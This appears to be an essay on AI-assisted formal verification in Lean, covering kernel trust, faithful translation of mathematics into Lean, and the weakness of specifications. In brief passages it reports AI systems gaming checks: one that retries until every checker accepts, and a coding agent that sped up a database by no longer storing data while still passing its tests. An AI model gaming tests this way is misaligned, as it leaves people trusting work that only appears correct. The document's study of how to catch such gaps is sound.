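Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that Lean's kernel does too much. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replied that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date, since it took two bugs to defeat it. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but a second checker adds less protection against an AI system that keeps trying until every checker accepts, because such a system is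 effectively searching for combinations of bugs.

The developers have since tried to remove this kind of bug with proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof of its consistency. Con-leche can check the whole of mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Because the proof is itself written in Lean, Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption necessary if con-leche accepts everything that follows in Lean's logic.

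*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ordinary set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals added. These cardinals are a kind of very large infinite set. Anyone who trusts what that theory proves about numbers can therefore trust what Lean's logic proves about them.

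Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code it needs to run. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program uncovered a buffer overflow in this runtime. To guard against such errors, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's runtime is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so it makes sense to check important proofs with both versions.

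### OpenAI's 722 papers and four questions for the reader

No kernel can tell whether a theorem is the one its readers have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained what this code is worth in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposed that readers ask four questions about any such code:

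1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody will be able to prove it.

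An error that makes a statement false will be found when someone tries to prove it, but one that makes the statement easier to prove may go unnoticed. OpenAI's release included a paper proving Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The Lean code for the paper proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

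Some theorems take a lot of work just to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them all. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are correct, probably because if one of the groups were wrongly defined, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because extra entries make it easier to prove that nothing is missing.

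Even the second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. As of November, nobody had systematically asked all four questions about OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports on 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims that a machine had checked a theorem. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

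### Whether the theorem holds and whether the prose is right

A machine-checked proof can establish the same main theorem as the accompanying paper without checking the paper's argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but does not always follow the paper's argument.

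For example, one lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is just fast enough for the sum to converge, whereas the Lean version uses a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. The weaker lemma is enough to prove the theorem. But if the paper's lemma were wrong, checking the Lean proof would not have revealed the error, and a mathematician would have to check the lemma separately before using it elsewhere.

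This happens because people usually tell the AI system to produce a proof that Lean accepts, and Lean has no access to the original argument. In a simpler experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot the correct claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. This helps someone who wants to know whether the claim is true, but it doesn't make the original proof correct.

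### Why no program can translate every text faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation, which they summarize by saying that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook author who picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the least n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

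The remark is trivial if N exists, but it may not. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no N for the remark to describe. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark. However, Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

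To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator must be able to tell whether N exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows why this is difficult. The problem, from his list of 1900, asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No such method exists, and polynomials can imitate programs. For any program P, there is a polynomial p with nine unknowns such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when P halts on input n. So N exists exactly when P runs forever on some input.

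Even a device that answered every halting question could not always settle whether P halts on every input. We could ask it about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if P runs forever on one of them, we would eventually find out. But if P halts on every input, we would keep asking forever, and no cleverer way of using the device works for all programs. The textbook's definition can also contain further layers of "for every" and "there is", and each added layer makes the question harder. Bastounis and colleagues use "any computational problem" to mean any problem that needs only a fixed number of such layers. Their translator has to handle all such problems, which is as hard as deciding every statement of arithmetic.

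The theorem assumes that the translator must always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. As with Rice's theorem, the task becomes much easier if the translator may also reply that it cannot tell. The translator could also use a different Lean function for the least element, one that requires a proof that the set is not empty. The author's unproved assumption would then show up as a gap in the proof. Human translators cannot do any better, and mathematicians generally expect an author to prove that a number exists before using it.

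The theorem also has little to do with the errors that occur in practice. A patient reader can notice the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives without solving the halting problem. The paper's practical warning is convincing because of its examples. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. It reported success with 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined that book could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

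### A sorting program that sorts nothing

A program can meet its specification and still be useless. Suppose we want a program that sorts lists of numbers, and we specify only that its output must be in increasing order, with repeats allowed. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The table uses the input 3, 1, 2 to show how the specification improves as we add requirements.

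| What the output must satisfy | An output that is allowed |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, with each number as often as in the input | 1, 2, 3 |

Only the last specification rules out every wrong answer. We can confirm this without looking at any program, by proving that any two lists satisfying it for the same input must be equal. But the specification still permits a program that tries every order until it finds the right one, and 20 different numbers have more than two billion billion orders. If we sort customers by age instead of sorting plain numbers, the specification also doesn't determine the order of customers of the same age, and someone has to decide whether that order matters.

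AI systems do find such gaps. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests. The article also describes a compression program with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it always gives back the original. This is an excellent requirement, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. The no-crash theorems for the 123 libraries are weaker still, because a library that ignored its input and stopped would satisfy most of them. These theorems are useful because the libraries already worked and had users who would notice if they stopped working.

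### How to check a specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, observe that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked an AI model to formalize some of the company's software in Lean and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it does not show whether the code is correct. If the same model writes the specification, the mathematical description of the code and the proof, it may make the same mistake in all three.

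One remedy is to separate writing the specification from proving it. In the Signal project, an agent drafted the specification under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs. Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it proved the approved specification, so the agents searching for proofs could not make their task easier by changing the theorem.

Another approach takes the specification from something that already exists, as the fuzzing project did. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* does this for translating programs from Rocq to Lean. People define once what it means for a translation to preserve a program's behavior, and software then generates the specification for each program from its source code, so the amount of human checking doesn't grow with the number of programs. But the method also preserves any mistakes in the original program.

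People can also test a specification before proving anything with it. They can check it on cases where they know the right answer, or put a known bug into the program and see whether the proof still goes through. If the proof does go through, the specification is missing something. When a trusted program for the same task exists, they can compare the two automatically. Besides the 123 libraries, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To compare the interpreter with standard Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the rest were known exceptions.

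These methods work best when people can say what the right answer is, or have an older program that gives it. Neither is available for a requirement such as "no harm comes to humans", though people could still judge individual cases, including ones where two draft specifications disagree.
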